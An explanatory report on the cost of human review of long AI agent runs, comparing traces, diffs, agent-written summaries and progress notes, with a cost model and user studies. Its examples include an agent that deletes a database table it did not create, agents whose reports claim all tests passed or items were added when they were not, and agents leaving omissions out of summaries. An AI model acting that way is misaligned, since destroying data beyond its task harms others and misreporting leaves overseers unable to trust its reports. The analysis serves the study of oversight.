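# Agent-written summaries and diffs as a way to cut the cost of reviewing long agent runs

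## What a reviewer reads when an agent has worked for hours

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that uses software tools to run commands, edit files, search code or click through a website. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model an instruction, carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result so that the model can choose the next action. A step is one action and its result. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final report. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with its instructions, reasoning text, actions and results in order.

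A person usually has to approve an agent's work at a checkpoint, a point in the run where they review what the agent has done before it continues or before anyone accepts the result. The human time this takes is the review cost. In programming, the usual checkpoint is the pull request, a set of proposed code changes with a written description, which a developer submits for review before merging it into the shared code. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) describes Copilot opening a draft pull request, working in the background and then requesting review. If the reviewer comments and asks for changes, Copilot starts a new session, which produces more work to review.

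Few people watch while the agent works. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work and found that they did most of their checking after the agent had finished. These developers had mostly handed over small tasks, though, which leave records short enough for a person to read.

### How long the record gets

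Tasks have grown longer. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

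A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent spends on it. METR explains that when agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. The exact horizons are also less certain than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. That growth is a concern for reviewers because, if the record lengthens in proportion to the task, two doublings turn half an hour of reading into two hours.

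The number of steps in a run varies widely. In August 2025 the toolmaker Augment Code was already designing for 50 to 100 tool calls between user messages. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reproduces notes that a Claude model kept while playing a Pokémon game, and one entry is labeled step 14,557. If a person needs half a minute to read and understand each step, 60 steps take half an hour and 14,557 steps take about 121 hours, or three working weeks. Nobody will read that much, and a reviewer who did would spend most of the time on file listings and repeated searches.

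So the reviewer starts with something shorter, or at least different. It has four common forms, and a small invented example helps to tell them apart.

An online shop's monthly sales report leaves out invoices from the last evening of the month. A developer asks an agent to fix it, and the agent takes 60 steps. In steps 1 to 14 it reads files and reproduces the fault. In steps 15 to 27 it changes how the whole shop converts dates, runs the full set of automated tests, sees two billing tests fail, and restores the files. At step 33 it deletes a database table called "tmp_invoices", whose old rows were interfering with its queries. No earlier step created that table, so it existed before the run. The agent then repairs the report's own query, changing 40 lines in two files, 14 in the query and 26 in its tests. It runs the report's 18 tests, which pass, and opens a pull request without running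 the full set again.

### The raw trace

A trace is the part of the trajectory that an interface shows to the user, often with short summaries between the steps. The harness logs each action and result as it occurs, so a raw trace doesn't depend on what the agent remembers or chooses to mention.

For the shop, the raw trace records everything that happened. A patient reader finds the failed first attempt, the two billing tests that broke, and the deletion at step 33, and can tell from the earlier steps that the agent never made the table it removed. But the deletion is one line among sixty steps, and nothing marks it as more important than the file listing before it.

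Only part of a raw trace is measurement. The harness records which commands ran and what they returned, but the model writes the reasoning text between them. If that text gives a reason for deleting a table, the reviewer still has to check whether the reason is true.

Toolmakers have made traces easier to reach. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each commit (a saved set of changes) from its agent now has a permanent link to the full session logs. GitHub's documentation also gives a command that prints the logs or streams them live. These links let a reviewer drill down from a short account to the underlying steps or files to check a point, but the reviewer still needs a reason to open them.

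### The diff

A diff is a list of the differences between two versions of a set of files. A program compares the files from before and after the run and prints the lines that were removed and the lines that were added. The program does not use a language model, and the same two versions always produce the same diff.

The shop's diff shows 40 changed lines. Without trusting the agent, a reviewer can read the new query and judge whether it handles the end of the month correctly. The length of the diff depends on the net change rather than the work behind it, so it would be identical if the agent had taken 600 steps to arrive at the same 40 lines. This is much of the appeal of diffs for long runs, though an agent that spends hours building a whole application will leave a diff of thousands of lines.

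A diff compares the files at the start of a run with the files at the end, so it omits anything that didn't change them. The shared date code was the same at the end as at the start, so the diff doesn't show the abandoned attempt to edit it, and the reviewer doesn't learn that the obvious alternative breaks billing. The diff also doesn't show which tests the agent ran or failed to run, because they changed no files. It omits the deletion because the table was in a database. If a colleague needed those rows, the agent did harm that the diff doesn't show, even though the run ended in a correct fix.

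Completeness also holds only for the files that the program tracks, and the gaps can be surprising. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a built-in record of file edits that lets the user rewind a session. The record covers changes made with the agent's own editing tools, but not changes made by running shell commands, and it usually misses edits by subagents, which are helper agents that do parts of the job for the main one. Anthropic advises users to also use a version control system such as Git. Claude Code saves a state before each user message, so a 60-step run that starts from a single message has one saved state at its beginning and none between the failed attempt and the successful one. (Anthropic also calls these saved states "checkpoints", but no person reviews anything at them.)

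A tool that saved states more often could also show the abandoned attempt, as a diff between step 14 and step 26. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, has a command for comparing saved states within a session. It does not track files outside the working directory, and according to its documentation, diffs of binary files, such as images, may not be useful.

### The change summary and the work report

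A change summary is the agent's prose account of what it changed and why. A pull request description is the standard example. A work report is a broader account, given at some point in a conversation, of what the agent did, checked and achieved. The model writes both from whatever remains of the run in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

For the shop, the agent might write: "The monthly report now includes invoices from the last evening of the month. The old query compared dates in two different time zones. I added three tests, and all tests pass." A reviewer reads this in ten seconds and learns the cause of the bug, which could take several minutes to work out from the changed lines.

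The summary's statement that "all tests pass" is an unfaithful claim, meaning one that the trajectory contradicts or does not support, because only 18 tests ran after the final change. The summary also leaves out the deleted table, which is an omission, meaning something that happened and matters to the reviewer but is not mentioned. The agent could have written that it had first tried the shared date code and broken billing, that it had removed an old table, and that it had not rerun the full tests. Nothing in the procedure makes the agent include these facts, and a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot tell whether it is accurate and complete. Even a summary that mentioned the deletion could mislead through its wording. "Cleaned up a temporary table" would pass on the agent's guess, based on the first three letters of the table's name, that nobody wanted the contents.

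When a long run fills the context window, many harnesses use compaction, which Anthropic describes in an article on long-running applications as replacing the earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue with a shortened history. A report written in the fourth hour may therefore rest on a summary of the first three. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide for developers, warns that a model condensing its own history can lose details and subtle constraints, and that a false statement in the summary can cause errors in the work that follows. Claude Code keeps the original messages on file after summarizing, but the agent may write its report without going back to them.

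### The progress note

A progress note is a record the agent writes during a run so that a person or a later session can pick up the work. The model again writes from its context, but for a different reader, so the contents differ. Anthropic's article describes harnesses that wipe the context and start a fresh agent, which depends on a structured handoff containing the state of the work and the next steps. OpenAI's guide includes a customer-support template for a similar running summary of at most 200 words, with headings that include the steps tried and their results, the current status and blockers, and the next recommended step. The template also has the model mark uncertain facts as unverified instead of guessing.

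An agent continuing the work in a new session needs to know about dead ends, so progress notes tend to include them, while change summaries leave them out. The Pokémon entry at step 14557, for example, records that a certain wall has no way through, so that the agent will stop trying. In the shop case, an agent writing a note at step 28 would probably record that changing the shared date code breaks two billing tests, which is useful to the reviewer and missing from the diff. The note would not mention the table deletion, which came five steps later. Even an updated note might omit it, because the next agent can finish the report without knowing about it.

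### Computed and written accounts

Products often mix the forms. Augment Code's *Agent Turn Summary* (2025) introduced a one-line summary of counts at the end of each agent response, such as "32 tool calls, 3 files modified", with details that the user can open. For the shop, it would read "60 tool calls, 2 files modified", which is accurate but doesn't show that one of the calls deleted a table. Google considers scrolling through raw tool calls tedious, so agents on its development platform Antigravity produce task lists, implementation plans, screenshots and browser recordings, under the slogan "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". A recording of the repaired page is closer to evidence, at least about that page, than a fully ticked task list, which only shows what the agent claims to have done.

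The most important distinction is therefore between accounts that a program computes and accounts that the agent writes, whatever the product calls them. A reviewer can know in advance what a computed account leaves out. Anthropic and Kiro publish lists of what theirs omit, and a team that worries about databases can log database commands separately. A written account can cover anything that happened in any part of the system, along with the reasons, but what it omits differs from run to run, and the agent being reviewed decides what to leave out.

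In the same article, Anthropic's engineer reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human observer finds it obviously mediocre. The tendency was strongest in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. This is one developer's experience with particular Claude models, and the article gives no error rate. Overrating a web page's design is also different from misreporting which tests ran. Still, the finding makes it unwise to assume that an agent's account of its work is accurate just because the agent did the work.

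An experiment can test whether summaries and diffs solve the reviewer's problem. Researchers would plant errors in runs of 60, 600 and 6,000 steps, some in the changed lines and some elsewhere, like the deleted table. One group of reviewers would get a summary or a diff at each checkpoint, and another would get the full trajectory. The researchers would then measure whether the first group's review time per checkpoint stays flat as runs lengthen, and how many more errors that group misses than the second.

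## A cost model: when a summary keeps review time flat

The illustrative model below gives a rough idea of what such an experiment would find. Its numbers are round guesses, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

If a reviewer needs *a* minutes to read one step, a run of *n* steps takes *a·n* minutes. At twelve seconds a step (*a* = 0.2), 100 steps take 20 minutes and 1,000 steps take 200. This assumes a faster reader than the one who needed three weeks for the Pokémon game.

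A reviewer who starts from a summary reads it in *r* minutes and then checks *m* of its claims against the record, at *v* minutes each. With probability *p* something looks wrong, and the reviewer drills down into a fraction *f* of the steps. Averaged over many runs, the cost in minutes is:

r + m·v + p·f·a·n

If the summary takes 3 minutes to read and the reviewer checks five claims at a minute each, reading and checking take 8 minutes however long the run is. If there is a 0.1 chance of a drill-down, and a drill-down covers half the steps, drilling down adds an average of 0.01 minutes per step in the run.

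| Steps in the run | Reading every step (minutes) | Starting from a summary (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 108 |

Below about 42 steps, reading everything is quicker than using the summary. Above that, the summary saves much more time as runs get longer, but average review time still doubles between 100 and 1,000 steps and then rises sixfold by 10,000. Review times also vary widely. At 1,000 steps, nine reviews in ten take 8 minutes and the tenth takes 108, so a team that sets aside 15 minutes for each will overrun on one in ten.

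For review time to stay flat, p·f has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. The fraction *f* could shrink this way if a drill-down always covered the same number of steps. For example, if every claim in the summary linked to the 20 steps behind it, following up a suspicion would take 4 minutes in a run of any length. A link to the whole session log, like the one GitHub attaches to each commit, isn't enough, because the reviewer still has to find the right place in the log.

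The probability *p* is likely to rise as runs get longer, since a longer run contains more that can look odd. If each block of 100 steps has an independent 10% chance of raising a suspicion, the chance over 1,000 steps is 65%, and the average review takes 73 minutes instead of 18.

### More checkpoints, or a diff

A team can also keep each review short by stopping the agent every 100 steps. Each checkpoint then takes 9 minutes to review, regardless of the run's length or any change in *p* and *f*. But a 1,000-step run has ten checkpoints, which take 90 minutes to review, compared with 18 minutes for a single review at the end. The extra 72 minutes let the reviewer correct errors earlier. For example, the reviewer can catch an error from step 90 at step 100, before the agent has built another 900 steps on it.

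This requires the reviewer to look only at the new steps. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, assume instead that the reviewer rereads everything produced so far, so review time at each checkpoint grows in proportion to the accumulated work. Under that assumption, they prove that a fixed number of checkpoints should be concentrated early, with each gap at least as long as the one before. If a summary made every checkpoint take the same time to review, the same model would space them almost evenly.

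Luo and Ding tested several review schedules on the related-work sections of 40 research papers. An agent wrote each section in ten stages, with three reviews. Reviewing after stages 1, 4 and 9 meant reading 1,122 tokens (word fragments) of draft, compared with 1,797 for reviewing after stages 7, 8 and 9, and the quality scores were nearly the same. Language models did both the reviewing and the judging, so the reduction in text read may not save a human reviewer time.

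The time it takes to review a diff depends on the size of the net change. If each changed line takes *b* minutes to review and the diff has *L* lines, the review takes b·L minutes. A longer run takes more time to review only if the extra steps increase *L*, as when an agent adds a new screen to an application every 50 steps.

An agent can take many steps and change very little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions but made only two changes to the outside world, the new account name and the misdirected message. A reviewer could read a list of those changes in seconds and see the problem. A diff of the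 files would be empty, because both changes were in the chat system.

### What five checks catch

Review time stays at 8 minutes because the reviewer checks five claims whether the report has 20 or 200. How many false claims the reviewer catches depends on whether their number grows with the report.

Suppose 10% of a report's claims are false (later sections give measured rates), the reviewer checks five at random, and each check always shows whether the claim is true. The probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the reviewer finds at least one false claim about 41% of the time. This chance barely depends on the report's length. But a report of 200 claims contains 20 false ones, and five checks find only 0.5 of them on average. The checks are useful as a warning, because finding one false claim is a reason to read much more.

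Now suppose exactly one claim is false, such as the shop agent's statement that all tests pass. A reviewer who checks five claims has a 25% chance of finding it among 20 claims and a 2.5% chance among 200. To have a 25% chance with the longer report, the reviewer would have to check 50 claims, which takes 50 minutes. If review time stays constant as reports grow, the chance of finding a single serious error falls.

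Five clean checks are also weak evidence about the rest of the report. At 95% confidence, they rule out only a false-claim rate above 45%. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) uses the same statistics to ask when a team can stop reviewing an AI's drafts altogether. Showing that the error rate is below *q* takes about 3/q audits without a failure, or about 300 for a rate of 1%.

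Even a real check can miss a false claim. Lijo uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding a defect within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If a false claim took five minutes to expose on average, a one-minute check would expose it only 18% of the time, and the 41% above would fall to about 9%.

### Why sampling misses omissions

All of this concerns claims the agent made, and checking those claims, however carefully, does not test whether the agent left anything out. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, a first-hand account from August 2026, describes how a conscientious reviewer can miss an omission.

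The user had sent an agent to tidy a folder of personal notes. The agent collected the bookmarks into one table and deleted 474 files. In its report, the agent explained what the files had contained, why the content belonged in the new format, and which few files it had kept. The user checked the work by counting the deletions in the version history, opening four of the kept files, and comparing about eight rows of the table with the original notes, and found no discrepancies.

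Later that night, a separately written extraction program found 196 more links. The agent's program had taken only the first link from each note, and 90 notes held more than one. The table grew from 723 rows to 919, so more than a fifth of the links had been missing. The user could recover the deleted files only because they were still in the version history.

Partly by bad luck, the sampled rows all came from notes with a single link, which the faulty program handled correctly. A reviewer who happened to trace a row back to a note with two links might have noticed the second, but a missing link has no row of its own, so no sample of rows can select it. Checking eight of the original notes for every link would have taken about the same effort and probably exposed the error. If each of the 723 rows came from a separate note, the 90 affected notes are about one in eight, and a random sample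 of eight would have included at least one of them about two times in three.

The account recommends checking a claim of completeness by comparing the whole inventory, which a program can do without adding reading time. Comparing counts is not enough. In a small exercise that accompanies the account, one faulty output replaces a link with a wrong one but leaves every total unchanged, so the error shows up only when each note is compared with its own links.

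Some omissions don't involve lost data. On the same night, the user had eight agents converting eight code repositories in parallel. All eight reported success, but none had updated the shared tracking document with the combined results. Each report could be true, and checking any one of them would not have revealed the missing update.

The summary's failure to mention the shop's deleted table is an omission of this kind. A reviewer won't find the deletion by checking five sentences of the summary, but will find it immediately by comparing lists of the shop's tables from before and after the run. This comparison is possible only if someone thought of databases beforehand.

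### When the saved minutes are worth it

A summary saves review time but lets more errors through. It saves time on average if the minutes saved in review exceed the added chance of a missed error multiplied by the minutes needed to fix that error. If the added chance is 0.1, a summary that saves 11 minutes on a 100-step run is worth using only if a missed error takes less than 110 minutes to fix. At 1,000 steps the summary saves 182 minutes, so the limit rises to 1,820 minutes.

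For the shop's run of 60 steps, the summary saves 3.4 minutes and the limit is 34 minutes. If restoring the deleted table would take a colleague two working days, or 960 minutes, the developer should read the whole trace. At 1,000 steps, the same risk would be worth taking if the added chance of a miss were still 0.1, but that assumption favors the summary. If the added chance rose to 0.5 because a longer run hides more, the limit would be 364 minutes, and the developer should again read the whole trace.

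Lijo publishes the same rule under the name "break-even defect cost". For example, saving 18 minutes per task while adding three defects per hundred tasks is worthwhile if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to put right. Lijo also applies the rule to an earlier experiment, in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. The consultants finished sooner but were wrong more often, and the break-even was about 48 minutes. Consultants without AI needed 38 minutes for the entire task, so the saving was worthwhile only if undoing a wrong answer took at most about 10 minutes longer than doing the task by hand.

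The person who saves review time is often not the person harmed by a missed error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how hard to check an AI's output by weighing what they personally gain and lose, while the employer has its own stake in the result. Each additional bit of effort catches fewer errors and is more burdensome than the last. The paper proves that a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can move a worker from checking the output to accepting it unchecked. So under pressure, the five checks in the formula may drop straight to zero rather than decrease gradually.

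A persuasive summary could have the same effect by making the reviewer expect fewer errors. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes of work per task and loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are paid for. (This takes five minutes as the average time to find a defect and ten hours as the cost of missing one.)

Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that could look up each of the nine figures in a financial brief. Thirty percent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. The prompt set a penalty for every lookup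 and every missed error, and a model that follows such penalties is weak evidence of how a tired developer would review. The experiment does, however, separate the effect of a reviewer's expectations from the effect of the work's quality.

### Notes written from earlier notes

After several rounds of compaction, the agent writes its report from a summary of a summary. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has about a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites (0.95¹⁰) and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. A loss too small to notice in one note becomes serious over a long run, even though the final note is as short and readable as the first.

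Measured losses are larger and less regular. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, planted 20 unusual project rules, such as deploying only to servers in the EU, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns and had a model condense the conversation repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third. A constant survival rate of 91% per round would have left 75% after three rounds. The compression also became tighter each time, which may account for some of the difference. The model kept working and broke the lost rules without any sign that something was missing.

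A fact missing from one summary can also reappear in a later one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) had chains of eight agents explore small artificial worlds with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For the two strongest models, a rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89% and 87% of the time, and a rule missing from one note appeared in the next 14% and 15% of the time. Late notes stated about half of the rules. But these agents could rediscover a lost rule by playing, because the rule still held. An agent that deleted a table at step 33 will not come across the deletion again, so the simple formula without recovery fits one-off events better.

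The remedy is to write each note from the full record. Liu compared the chains with a single agent that remembered all eight rounds of play. On the ten worlds where each model's chain had lost the most, the two strongest models regained 70% and 82% of the lost score when the writer of each note could read the full record. The notes were no longer than before. Asking the writer to revise the old note, or to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed and ruled out, changed little. These results come from artificial worlds and don't measure the loss in real software work, but the remedy is easy to adopt wherever the harness already stores the log, and it adds no review time.

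### Errors that are not random

The model so far assumes that every claim in the summary is equally likely to be false and every fact equally likely to be left out. This assumption is more likely to fail than any other in the model.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined what agents' summaries lose in real coding sessions. The summaries dropped about 6% of users' feature requirements, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can reread its own files to recover the goal and the progress so far, while an instruction not to do something often exists only in the conversation. In the shop, "don't touch the invoice tables" would belong to the group that summaries drop most often. An agent that has lost this instruction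 cannot report having broken it, and its summary will look no worse.

The same paper tracked three rules against cheating through long programming runs, using a language model to judge which ones each summary still contained. On average, one rule was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. If every rule had the same two-in-three chance of surviving each round, almost none would remain after ten. Evidently some facts survive summarizing much more reliably than others, so an average survival rate doesn't accurately describe either kind.

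Errors also cluster early in a run. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analyzed, half of the original mistakes had occurred by 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap before the failure became visible was two-thirds of the run's length. A reviewer who reads the first fifth of the steps would therefore see more than half of the mistakes, but might not recognize them that early. An AI model did the annotation, and most of the runs were far shorter than the ones this report considers. Early mistakes are still a particular concern because a harness condenses the opening steps first.

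A reviewer who knows where errors gather can do better than the random model. If the one false claim among 200 is always among the ten about testing, five checks there find it half the time instead of 2.5% of the time. But if the false claims are the ones that look too dull to check, five checks may never find them. The formula also leaves out fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited budget and argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can have worse outcomes than one that refers five. Its results come from modeling, without human subjects, but 500 approvals at one minute each would take more than eight hours.

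### Published measures of oversight cost

Few researchers have quantified the resources oversight requires, and they have used different units. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a finished one. If an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to a factor of 3.6, however good the drafts are.

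Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from the company Scale AI, measure how many cases a person must review for the combined system to be reliable enough. Their agents audited hospital records, answering questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. The system accepts a verdict if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a clinician. Its reliability is

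R = c·s + (1 − c)·h

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *s* is the agent's success rate on those cases, and *h* is the success rate of human review. The cost per case is the price of running the agent plus the price of a review times the share reviewed. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 cases, using half of the cases to set each threshold and the other half to test whether the system met the target.

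GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so reviewers checked fewer cases that didn't need review. This corresponds to a better-targeted *p* in the formula at the start of this section. An agent's statements about its own work can save review time if they help the reviewer decide where to look.

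The exact gap deserves some caution because agents tend to report the same few confidence percentages. The review threshold can therefore move only in jumps, and a system may send many more cases to review than the target requires. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax-M3 needed review of 33.9%, even though the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and met the target only when every case was reviewed.

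More important for long runs, no clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review succeeds 90% of the time. They report that GPT-5.4 would still qualify if that rate fell to about 81%, and Sonnet 5 if it fell to about 68%. They also count reviewed cases rather than minutes, and their simple cost formula assigns every review the same cost. At nine minutes a review, 100 cases would take 353 minutes of review with GPT-5.4 and 266 with Sonnet 5. Experiments with human reviewers are needed to test whether a review still takes nine minutes, and still succeeds 90% of the time, when the agent has worked ten times as long.

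## Experiments in which people checked agent runs from summaries

In the most relevant experiments so far, people who reviewed an agent's work succeeded well under 90% of the time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which a person supervises an agent operating a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents. The researchers first watched people use the system's ordinary trace, then compared three ways of summarizing a finished run, and finally tested a new interface based on their findings.

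### The ordinary trace

Magentic-UI starts with a plan that the user can edit. As the agent works, the trace shows a text description of each action with a link to a screenshot. The user can collapse each stage of the plan into a short summary, and the final answer comes with a summary of the process.

Participants ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to leave the agent alone and come back later. They asked it to put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in a shopping cart, to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and to work out how much two adults with children aged five and two would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent.

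Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. Looking at the cart would have exposed the unfaithful claim.

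In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. A list of recipes doesn't show that the agent missed a section. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes but decided that five was probably enough.

The aquarium task went wrong mostly because the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

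Many participants checked only the final result, or opened the trace only when the result looked unlikely. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. In the cost model, the probability *p* of a drill-down therefore depends on how odd the answer looks, and a total based on a guessed ticket price looks no odder than one based on a real one.

Nine of the twelve participants found the text, screenshots or plans too wordy, repetitive or hard to understand. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a shorter account would have helped them.

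### Flowchart, Citation and Specification

For the next study, the researchers wrote summaries of finished runs by hand, in three formats. The aquarium question illustrates how they differ.

A Flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. For the aquarium, the boxes might contain "find the daily ticket prices", "find the price of a family pass", "multiply the daily total by four" and "subtract", followed by the answer. Clicking a box shows the relevant screenshot with the important part highlighted.

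A Citation summary is a short paragraph that gives the answer, the justification and an account of the process. It might explain that four days of tickets cost more than a family pass, with each price underlined. Clicking a price opens the screenshot it came from.

A Specification has a list of requirements and a list of assumptions. Requirements are conditions that a correct answer must meet, and someone could write them before the run starts. For example, the prices must cover both adults and both children, and the daily total must cover four visits. Each requirement has a box that is checked if the agent met it. Assumptions are choices that affect the answer but are hard to foresee, such as treating the family as living outside Washington State or as wanting no guest passes.

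The list of assumptions is the most useful idea in these designs because it shows reviewers choices they would not have thought to look for. In the shop example, "assumed that nobody needed the old rows in tmp_invoices" would have alerted the developer to the deletion. But someone has to recognize the assumption and list it, and here the researchers did that.

Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the earlier study. Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and were returning to a finished answer. They judged each answer as correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information available. Each format had its own three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly. Participants always had access to the full trace.

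| Format | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time, all questions (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

The percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, so each format beat the one above it by only three judgments. The questions also differed between formats, and some may have been easier. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response for both wrong answers in the Citation set, but for only one of the two in each of the other sets. Times also varied greatly with the question. With Citation, participants averaged 294 seconds on wrong answers and 574 on the correct one.

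If the formats did cause the differences, the slower one would be worth using when it meets the break-even rule from the previous section. If one answer in ten is wrong, reviewers using Specification would miss 2.6 fewer errors per hundred reviews than those using Flowchart, but each review would take 134 seconds longer. The extra time would be worthwhile if a missed error took more than about 86 minutes to fix.

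With every format, reviewing a run took roughly as long as participants expected the task to take them by hand. Their estimates, made before each review, averaged between 7.1 and 7.7 minutes depending on the format. The reviews took 6.5 minutes with Flowchart or Citation and almost 9 with Specification. These times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, so ordinary reviews would be shorter.

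Participants went back to the original trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. If each time was in a separate review, they checked the trace in 14 of 105 reviews, or 13%, which is close to the 10% assumed in the cost model. Some found it hard to connect Specification to what the agent had done, and one described the context as "very torn apart". Having to reconstruct the process may have made them slower but also more careful, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying further.

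### Why a reasonable process misled people

Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A sensible method can still produce a wrong answer. The right way to answer the aquarium question is to look up the prices, multiply by four and subtract, but the flowchart looks the same if the agent guesses one of the prices.

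A flowchart of the agent's process can help people notice a skipped step. One task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant correctly rejected the agent's answer because the process did not include reading the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children. If the agent had included that step but done it badly, the flowchart would not have shown the mistake.

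Researchers who use agents in their own work describe similar problems, including errors that a summary of the agent's plan would not have revealed. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers. One had confirmed that an agent followed the intended plan and only later found an error in the code that affected the result. Another discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000.

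Supporting evidence could also create false confidence. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study accepted wrong answers because they could see relevant screenshots or evidence for every criterion they had thought of. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had missed information, and several had not looked at every screenshot attached to a piece of evidence.

The summaries in this study were probably more faithful to the run than an agent's own would be. The researchers followed the trace even where it was wrong, checking a requirement's box if the trace recorded it as met. Their summaries therefore repeated the agent's mistakes, but an agent writing its own summary could add false claims or leave out an embarrassing step. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats what agents put in their summaries as a question to settle before asking how people read them.

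On average, participants ranked Specification as their favorite format and the full Magentic-UI trace last. But when eight of them ranked the formats by how well they would help validate an answer, the full trace came first.

### A checklist linked to the trace

For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the Specification format and recruited 12 new participants. In both conditions, participants could see the full trace, the screenshots and the agent's final summary. The new interface added highlighted passages, a short Citation-style paragraph, and the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the supporting part of the trace. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red X meant the evidence contradicted it. The study therefore measured the benefit of adding a guide to the trace and didn't test reviewing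 from a summary alone.

Each participant judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes. The agent used GPT-5, and the researchers again wrote the added material by hand.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 233 | 221 |
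| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

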